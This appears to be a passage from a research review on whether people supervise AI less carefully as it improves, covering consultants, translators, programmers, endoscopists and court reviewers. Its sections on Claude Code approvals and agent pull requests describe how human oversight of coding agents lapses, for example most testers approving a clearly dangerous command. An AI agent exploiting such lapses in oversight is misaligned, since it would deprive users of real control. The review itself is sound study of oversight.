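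### Training and copying

The training raised quality on the shoe questions slightly, by about 0.2 points. On the business case, trained consultants were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than consultants who had GPT-4 but no training, and they finished almost five minutes sooner. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference in time probably isn't (p = 0.02).

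Training in prompt writing teaches people to get more out of an AI, but it may also lead them to think that a good prompt produces a right answer. The result is a reason to test such training on cases the AI gets wrong, because an employer who tested it only on the shoe questions would have concluded that it worked.

The researchers also measured how much of GPT-4's text consultants kept. For each shoe question, they found the GPT-4 reply most similar to the consultant's answer and counted the character changes needed to turn one into the other. They scored the result from 0, if she had changed everything, to 1, if she had submitted the reply unchanged. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a consultant could get by changing a few words. Trained consultants tended to keep more.

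This much copying isn't good evidence of carelessness. A consultant who asked GPT-4 for five successive improvements and copied the last one would get the same copying score as if she had copied the first. Copying was also a sensible strategy on questions that GPT-4 answered well, and people who kept more of its text got better grades. The researchers attributed mistakes on the business case to consultants who adopted GPT-4's output blindly, but they measured copying only on the shoe questions, so the scores can't confirm this.

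### Consultants who handed over the whole task

A follow-up study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues looked at what consultants did with GPT-4. According to AllMind AI's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, a summary of the findings, it covered 244 consultants and nearly 5,000 interactions. That is also the number of consultants who had GPT-4 on the business case. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

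- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with GPT-4 continuously, questioning its replies and building on them.
- "Centaurs" (14%) kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for particular parts of the work.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over whole stretches of work, with little questioning or revision.

Self-automators were the fastest, and centaurs were the most accurate. Fortune (2026) reports that self-automators' work was less persuasive than that of the other two groups.

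The consultants chose their own way of working, so these results don't show that people should work like centaurs. Those who kept control of the analysis may have been better analysts to begin with, or may have noticed the clue in the interviews and had less use for GPT-4 afterwards. Only about 34 consultants were centaurs, so an estimate of their accuracy could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction.

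Some of the cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong answer. They were working hard by any of the usual measures, such as time or the number of messages, but the extra work gave them little independent evidence because the same model had made the mistake. Paying them to try harder might only have produced longer conversations with GPT-4, when going back to the interviews would have been more useful.

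MIT Sloan's article on the study suggests interfaces that make people answer some questions before they talk to the AI. That might have helped here, because a consultant who had already chosen a brand from the interviews would have noticed when GPT-4 recommended a different one.

### Thirteen models and one level of quality

Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali come closer to testing for a reversal, because Merali randomly assigned people to AIs of different strengths. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific. Each worked with one of 13 language models or with none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing a website test and writing a plan for a company in a crisis. People earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated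 it at least 5 out of 7.

The headline result is that each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by 8%. But the calculation includes people with no AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so some or all of the 8% could come from having an AI at all rather than a better one. Among people who had an AI, a tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model) went with about 6% less time, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

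Having an AI didn't clearly save time on average either. People with AI took about 100 seconds less than the 27 minutes that others took, a difference that could be due to chance. But their average base pay per minute, before any adjustment, was 50% higher. Since base pay was fixed, some of them must have finished very quickly. Someone who submits an answer after three minutes raises average pay per minute a lot but barely changes the average time. Some people may therefore have handed most of the task to the AI.

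Five of the nine tasks needed only analysis and writing, such as choosing between three steel suppliers. For these, Merali also collected 109 answers that 11 of the models had written without human help, and had experts grade them for quality by the same standard. People working alone averaged 3.52 out of 7, and people with an AI averaged 4.34.

| | AI alone | People using the AI | Effect of the person |
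|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| Strongest models | 5–6 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the models' own grades by 0.51 points. It made no visible difference to the people who used them, whose grades stayed near 4.35 whichever model they had. The estimated change is a fall of 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.33 to a rise of 0.27. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two trends (p is about 0.01). (The interval and this p-value are new calculations from the published estimates.)

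People's grades didn't clearly fall as their AI improved, so this isn't a reversal, but their work got none of the extra quality that the stronger models could have provided. As in Agarwal and colleagues' projection for GPT-5.6 Sol, people went from adding to the AI's performance to subtracting from it. The change was more extreme here, because the fact-checkers' accuracy in that projection was still predicted to rise.

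The size of the loss is uncertain, but people using the strongest models probably lost closer to one point than two. Merali reports that the best models averaged more than 6, but each model had only about ten answers, and the highest of 11 noisy averages is usually partly luck. On the fitted trend, a model trained with 10^26 calculations would average 5.0, and a grade of 6 would take about 90 times as much compute.

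Compute also measures only one kind of progress, because newer models often perform better with the same amount. Merali finds higher grades with newer models, but the analysis again counts people with no AI as month zero, so a one-off gain from having any AI would produce much the same trend.

### Why would people do worse than their AI?

Simple disengagement can't explain these grades. Someone who had stopped trying would have pasted the task into the AI and submitted its reply. With one of the strongest AI models, she would have scored 5 or 6 on average and probably earned the bonus for a few minutes' work. The more people did this, the closer the average grade would have come to the AI's. In the theoretical models of Dell'Acqua and of Qi and Wang, a person who saves effort can let the AI's mistakes through, but she never does worse than the AI alone. Something must have made people change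 or ignore answers that were better than their own.

Merali's main explanation is that people could improve a draft that was about as good as their own work, but their edits brought a much better one down towards their own level. A data analyst who doesn't know why a confidence interval matters might delete it to shorten a memo. Comparing each submission with the AI's replies, as the BCG researchers did, would show whether people were given good drafts and made them worse.

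But they may never have seen a good draft. A person who asks for "some ideas about suppliers" gets a less complete answer than one who pastes in the whole task. People with an AI rated how much they used it at only 3.6 out of 5 on average, so many probably did much of the work themselves. But poor prompting doesn't easily explain the flat trend. A stronger model should usually give a better answer even to a vague question, so poor prompting could keep the trend flat only if people wasted more of the ability of stronger models.

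Perhaps people stopped once the work seemed good enough, as Merali suggests. The pay scheme gave them some reason to stop there, because a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. But the average grade was below 5, so many missed a bonus that would have doubled their pay, and copying a strong model's output would have taken less effort than the work they did. This explanation therefore holds only if people misjudged the quality of their own work or the AI's. If it were right, they should also have finished sooner with stronger models, and the evidence for that is weak.

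They may also have worried about how copying would look. Work graded 0 or 1 earned nothing, and evidence of "bot usage" was a common reason for such a grade. People were allowed to use the AI they were given, but some may have rewritten its text to be safe. The freelancers in Almog's experiment followed good advice less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Suppose a strong model's answers average 5.5 and people's own work averages 3.5. If everyone either copied the model or ignored it, a grade of 4.35 would mean that only about four in ten had copied it. Some people could therefore have disengaged while others relied on the AI far too little. But copying and ignoring can't explain all the results, because no mixture of the two would reach 4.35 with a model that scores 3.5 alone. People using the weaker models must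 have improved their work by combining their own ideas with the AI's. I would guess that people using stronger models worked in much the same way, but that it helped less because they had less to add.

For an employer, the risk in this experiment was that staff would fail to use good work they already had. Making them check harder might not have solved this, and might have led to more harmful edits. It may be better to show people graded examples of their own work next to the AI's, so that they learn when to leave the AI's work alone. The result applies most directly to self-contained exercises, in which the instructions include everything the writer needs. A consultant who has worked with a client for years has information that no model has been given, so her changes are more likely to be improvements.

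### Translators did better with better models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same title, had a more encouraging result. Its experiment involved 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, then five more with one of 13 models or with none. Three experienced translators graded every translation out of 7. The participants earned $10 for the job and a $2 bonus for each translation whose grades averaged at least 6.

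Access to any AI model cut the average time per text from 10 minutes to just under 7. It also raised the average grade from 4.51 to 4.71, though that increase could be due to chance. Better models made a clearer difference. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. It also raised earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1%.

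This is some of the best evidence against a general rule that better AI leads to worse work. Each translator was randomly assigned one of many models, rather than one of two, and both speed and quality improved. If time is a fair measure of effort, quality rose while effort fell, though some of the time saved was probably typing time, as with the consultants' memos.

Several differences may explain why quality improved among the translators but not among the consultants, analysts and managers. Translators need little skill at prompting, because they can paste in the text and ask for a translation. They can also check each sentence against the original, whereas a strategy memo has no original to check against. The higher threshold for the bonus gave them a reason to aim for a 6. They also translated five texts with the same model, which gave them more chance to learn what it was good at.

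The two experiments may also disagree less than they seem to. The later one graded only 167 people who used an AI on the analysis and writing tasks, and its confidence interval just includes the translators' gain of 0.25 points. It does fairly clearly rule out that people's grades rose as fast as the models' own. Merali's main results compare translators with one another, not with the models working alone, so the translators too may have improved more slowly than their AI.

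Slower translators saved the most time. Merali split the translators by how long they took on the first text, and a tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 21.1% for the slower half and 4.9% for the faster half. Merali calls the slower half less skilled, but some of them may have been more careful. If so, some of the time saved with better models was time they would otherwise have spent getting the wording right. The average grade still rose, so the better drafts more than made up for any lost care.

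## Programmers: experiments and usage records

Programmers can check an AI's work by running it, while consultants can't test a strategy memo that way. But it isn't clear whether programmers check AI-written code less as it improves. Most experiments compare programmers with and without an AI. Records of real use show how people supervise coding tools, but rarely how many mistakes they miss.

### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

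METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and completed 246 of them. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

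Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The slowdown doesn't suggest that AI made the programmers careless. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. Their finished work was of similar quality with and without AI, and they spent about as long on changes that reviewers requested. If they had stopped checking, they would probably have accepted more suggestions, finished sooner and left more for reviewers to fix.

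The extra time doesn't show that the programmers worked harder. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Chatbot users in Yu and colleagues' experiment also reported less effort, although they didn't finish any sooner. Work that feels easier may also seem to go faster, which could partly explain why the programmers misjudged their speed.

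In Qi and Wang's model, a worker who overrates an AI reviews its output too little. These programmers overrated the time AI saved them but rejected most of what it wrote. Their misjudgment probably did more harm to their decisions about whether to use AI than to their review of its output. They were free to ignore it on any task, and on average they would have finished sooner if they had.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals range from a clear time saving to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the trial for that reason, so the true time saving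 is probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

Some programmers in the second trial worked on something else while they waited for an AI to finish. In these cases, the time a task took was a poor measure of how much attention they had given it, so even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether they were checking less.

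Estimates outside the trials are larger but less trustworthy. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

### Learning a new library

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes the effort to check always finds the truth. But programmers have trouble finding bugs in code they don't understand, and they learn to understand code partly by writing it. Using AI now could therefore make them worse at checking later.

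In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. All had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

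The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The AI group wasn't clearly faster. It took about 23 minutes and the other group took 25, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had more practice working out what had gone wrong.

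Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
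| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the other 12 averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. (These averages are new calculations.) The groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Still, the results suggest that AI doesn't have to prevent learning if people use it to understand the code.

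The time people spent was again a poor measure of how much they thought. Those who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code took the longest and learned the least. They resemble the BCG consultants who asked GPT-4 to check its own work. People who retyped the AI's code took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same.

Delegating made sense because participants earned a flat $150, Shen and Tamkin had told them to finish as fast as they could, and the assistant's code was correct. An employee who expected to use Trio for years would have more reason to learn it. Shen and Tamkin also didn't ask anyone to review AI-written code, so their experiment shows a loss of knowledge that would help people catch mistakes, but doesn't measure whether they catch fewer.

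An experiment with 55 programming students had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the students who used AI spent about a third less time on the tasks (16.4 minutes against 24.1) and scored lower on a quiz about the tasks, both immediately afterwards and later. At the later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the others.

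### Code that works but isn't secure

Running a program shows whether it works, but often not whether an attacker could break into it. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot helped them write code that worked, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody wrote a fully secure solution with or without it. Although the developers knew security would be evaluated, only a few considered it when using Copilot.

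This is weak evidence of effort crowd-out, or of over-reliance in the strict sense, because the developers left security holes without AI too.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment, found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, found only about 10% more security bugs with AI. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because coding assistants have improved so much since.

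### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Many programmers now use coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands on their own. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to require approval before each action by default, but users could turn this requirement off. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

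This could be a change in how people check rather than a decline in how much they check. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, she has to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. She may check fewer individual commands but pay more attention to whether the agent is solving the right problem.

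The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users are watching closely. Suppose that people interrupt in 1% of turns when they approve every action and in 21% when they approve none. If the share of sessions without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even if nobody becomes more watchful in either kind of session. (This calculation is new and treats all sessions as equally long.) If the gap between those two rates is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more often within at least one kind of session.

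Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Experienced users also differ from beginners in other ways. Anthropic notes that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February must have averaged about five a day, and was probably never a typical beginner.

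Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to showing what happens as the AI improves. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This 39% fall would also have happened if the agent had made 39% fewer mistakes and staff had caught the same share of them. To tell whether that share fell, Anthropic would also need to count the mistakes staff missed.

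People can give an agent more freedom without being careless. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people made 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from someone with expert knowledge of the task typically led to 12 actions by the agent, while a novice's led to five, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. However, Claude judged people's expertise from the transcripts, partly by what they asked the agent to verify, so it was more likely to count careful checkers as experts.

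### Do people read what they approve?

Users seem to take plans more seriously than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic says it introduced plans for approval partly because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. But a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, not because she caught a mistake.

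Most of the actions are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent and were asked, partway through, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may have become less attentive, or they may have learned that the requests were nearly always safe and stopped reading them.

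The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check by default, which gave it an interest in showing that people review commands poorly. But even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. Someone who stops approving each action may therefore give up very little real checking. Approving a plan doesn't fully replace approving each action, because the agent may choose a dangerous command after the person has approved the plan.

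### How people review AI-written changes

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, which others can review before it becomes part of the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and found no recorded review for 61%.

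That figure mostly reflects which projects the agents worked on. The table compares AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. (All but the first row are new calculations from the published counts.)

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people took part in the review | 6% | 17% |
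| Human review comments per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

People took part in reviewing AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones, but they left about 40% fewer review comments. Some of the checking may have taken the form of instructions to an AI agent, which the table leaves out. These instructions made up about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a bug may have read the code closely to find it. Comment counts also leave out people who read the code and approve it without commenting, and they include brief comments such as "thanks".

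The evidence from other records is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Reviewers may have been more careful with it, or the code may have needed more work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies have produced conflicting results on whether projects accept AI-written changes more or less often than human-written ones.

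AI can also give reviewers more to do. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from late 2024 in which an AI suggested a fix whenever a reviewer commented on a problem. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the system collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen and left the code's author to deal with them.

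The most direct sign of less checking comes from programmers' own reports. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that when they use AI, they review fewer pull requests, step through code line by line less often, and lose track more often of what their code is supposed to do. They reported no real change in how much they find and fix bugs. Such answers should be treated with caution, because programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

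### The missing experiment

A search found no experiments that randomly vary a coding assistant's accuracy and measure how carefully people review its code. Merali randomly gave data analysts models of different strengths, but measured how fast and how well the analysts worked, not how they checked the models' output. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command measured checking but didn't vary how reliable the agent was the rest of the time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that records from software projects show little about how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes.

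Such an experiment could give some programmers an assistant that gets one change in four wrong, and others an assistant that gets one in twenty wrong. Both groups would also see the same few planted bugs, so if the programmers with the better assistant caught fewer of them, that would show the assistant had made them less careful. Some of the bugs would have to be ones that automated tests miss, such as security holes, because programmers who run the tests will find the others however much they trust the AI. Recruiting should be easier than it was for METR, since nobody would have to work without AI.

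## Evidence from hospitals, courts and workplace surveys

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours, and mistakes in them harmed nobody. Doctors who use AI on real patients for months might become less careful with it, or worse at their jobs without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

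### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from days when it was off in the three months after.

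| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, but they are too rare for that to be very reassuring.

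If AI caused the fall, the doctors must have either kept a habit of waiting for the software's marks or lost some skill. The sensible saving of effort in Dell'Acqua's model wouldn't explain the fall, because the doctors knew when the software was off and so had no reason to expect it to catch what they missed.

The main weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. But the extra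 patients partly replaced screening work, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall.

I worry more about changes in who the patients were. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common after 60. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

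Detection on AI days was also lower than before the software arrived, although that difference could be chance. A change in patients could have lowered detection on both kinds of day. Switching the AI on and off by date controls for such a change only when comparing AI days with AI-free days in the same period. In that comparison, detection was about 3 points higher with AI, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 7.5 (a new calculation from the published counts).

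A proper trial of skill loss would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then compare the two groups on colonoscopies done without AI. Both groups would have gone through the same suspension of screening. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

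### Less effort on the day, or lost skill?

One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between a doctor deferring to a wrong AI suggestion at the bedside and a doctor gradually getting less practice at what the AI does for her as she turns her attention to other parts of the job. A lost skill takes longer to recover than careful attention, which a doctor can resume right away. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

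There is some direct evidence of short-term changes in how doctors work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI to help detect polyps. In Montreal, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their place in the doctor's daily schedule. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. Tiredness or inattention to the alerts is a better explanation than loss of skill, which would not reverse by the next morning. The pattern is only suggestive, though, because the difference between the two trends has a p-value of about 0.06, by a new calculation from the published intervals.

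A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

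| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2 (a new calculation from the published odds ratio), so they don't rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Both groups took longer to withdraw the camera while they had AI, the opposite of what effort crowd-out predicts. But the registry recorded this time only for some patients, and some of the extra time may have been spent dismissing false alarms.

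Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. If lack of practice were the cause, the Norwegian doctors should have been at greater risk, because they used AI for a whole phase while the Polish doctors worked without it on about half their cases. However, the Norwegian doctors might have lost some skill and recovered it early in the last phase.

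A longer study from Japan also found no decline in doctors' adenoma detection without AI over three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. However, the three years of extra experience could have masked a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study team included developers of the AI.

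In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East pointed out that in the Japanese study, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed. This answer is reasonable, but if the matching left differences that large, the study's reassuring result about skill is also weaker.

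I think the evidence for a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is weak. The evidence that AI changes how doctors visually examine the colon while they use it is somewhat better.

Skill loss could still become a bigger problem as AI improves, because a more reliable AI leaves fewer chances to practise catching its mistakes. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models a professional who learns only from cases in which the AI fails. To keep her skill constant, she has to work through at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases herself instead of just approving the AI's answer, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast she learns from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. With Bauer's figures for radiology, where the AI fails in 10% of cases, the share is 92%. If the AI failed in only 1% of cases, it would be 99%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that she learns only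 from failures. An endoscopist who finds a growth on an AI-free day gets practice whether or not the AI would have found it too, and planted mistakes could also provide practice. Bauer set the model's values from published figures and did not test the model. Bauer also notes that researchers dispute whether AI caused the Polish decline and that the Polish paper now carries a correction.

### Court reviewers who caught most of the AI's mistakes

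If a person who is sued over a debt never responds, the court can enter a default judgment for the company that sued. Since nobody is there to argue the other side, court staff have to check the company's paperwork themselves. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this work using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the case file that support its answer. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review real cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. The researchers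 judged the students' decisions against the majority view of three trained research assistants.

| Accuracy | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

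(The averages are new calculations from the published figures.)

Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and spent 26% less time on each requirement. They were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI's mistakes. The AI made about 7 mistakes in every 100 judgments, so students must have corrected at least 3 or 4 of them. But they got only about 1 more judgment right per 100 than the AI did, so they must also have changed about 3 of its right answers to wrong ones.

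Students still over-relied somewhat in the strict sense, accepting a few wrong recommendations on every type of requirement in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The benefits of following good advice outweighed these losses.

This is a counterexample to the idea that people who spend less time with an AI must be letting its mistakes through. The AI had already found the relevant page, so a student could check its answer by reading a quotation instead of searching about 55 pages. In terms of Dell'Acqua's model, the AI reduced both the effort of checking and the need for it. This is my interpretation, because the experiment didn't test the assistant without quotations.

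The results for defective cases are more mixed, which an employer who looked only at average accuracy would miss. Students with AI caught 17 of the 18 requests that didn't match the original complaint, compared with 11 for students without it. But they caught only 12 of the 19 defects in the debtor's address, compared with 13 for students without AI.

The court's own record shows that people can check poorly without AI. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, but it had refused none. The students had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff, so the AI might help more in a real court, or tired staff might accept more of its mistakes. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

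### What workers say about their own effort

Surveys cover a much wider range of work. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who regularly used generative AI in their jobs. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort it had taken compared with working without AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

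This fits the theory that trust in AI reduces effort, but doesn't establish it. Someone who asks an AI to tidy up a list will probably trust it and think little about the result, because the task is easy. Each respondent also supplied both ratings, so someone who likes to seem careful might report low trust and a lot of thinking.

The survey can't show that decisions got worse, because nobody checked the respondents' work. Even an accurate report of low effort wouldn't show how many mistakes a respondent missed.

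*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment that avoids some of these problems by assigning AI at random. Participants did simple tasks such as arithmetic and editing a sentence. AI lowered self-rated effort on 17 of the 24 tasks. Average effort fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but AI did not clearly save time. These results match those in the team's earlier paper, which probably drew on much of the same data.

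In the same research, when people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly *more* effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). They chose it more often for harder tasks, which probably explains why the difference changed direction. Surveys of people who choose when to use AI could mislead in the same way.

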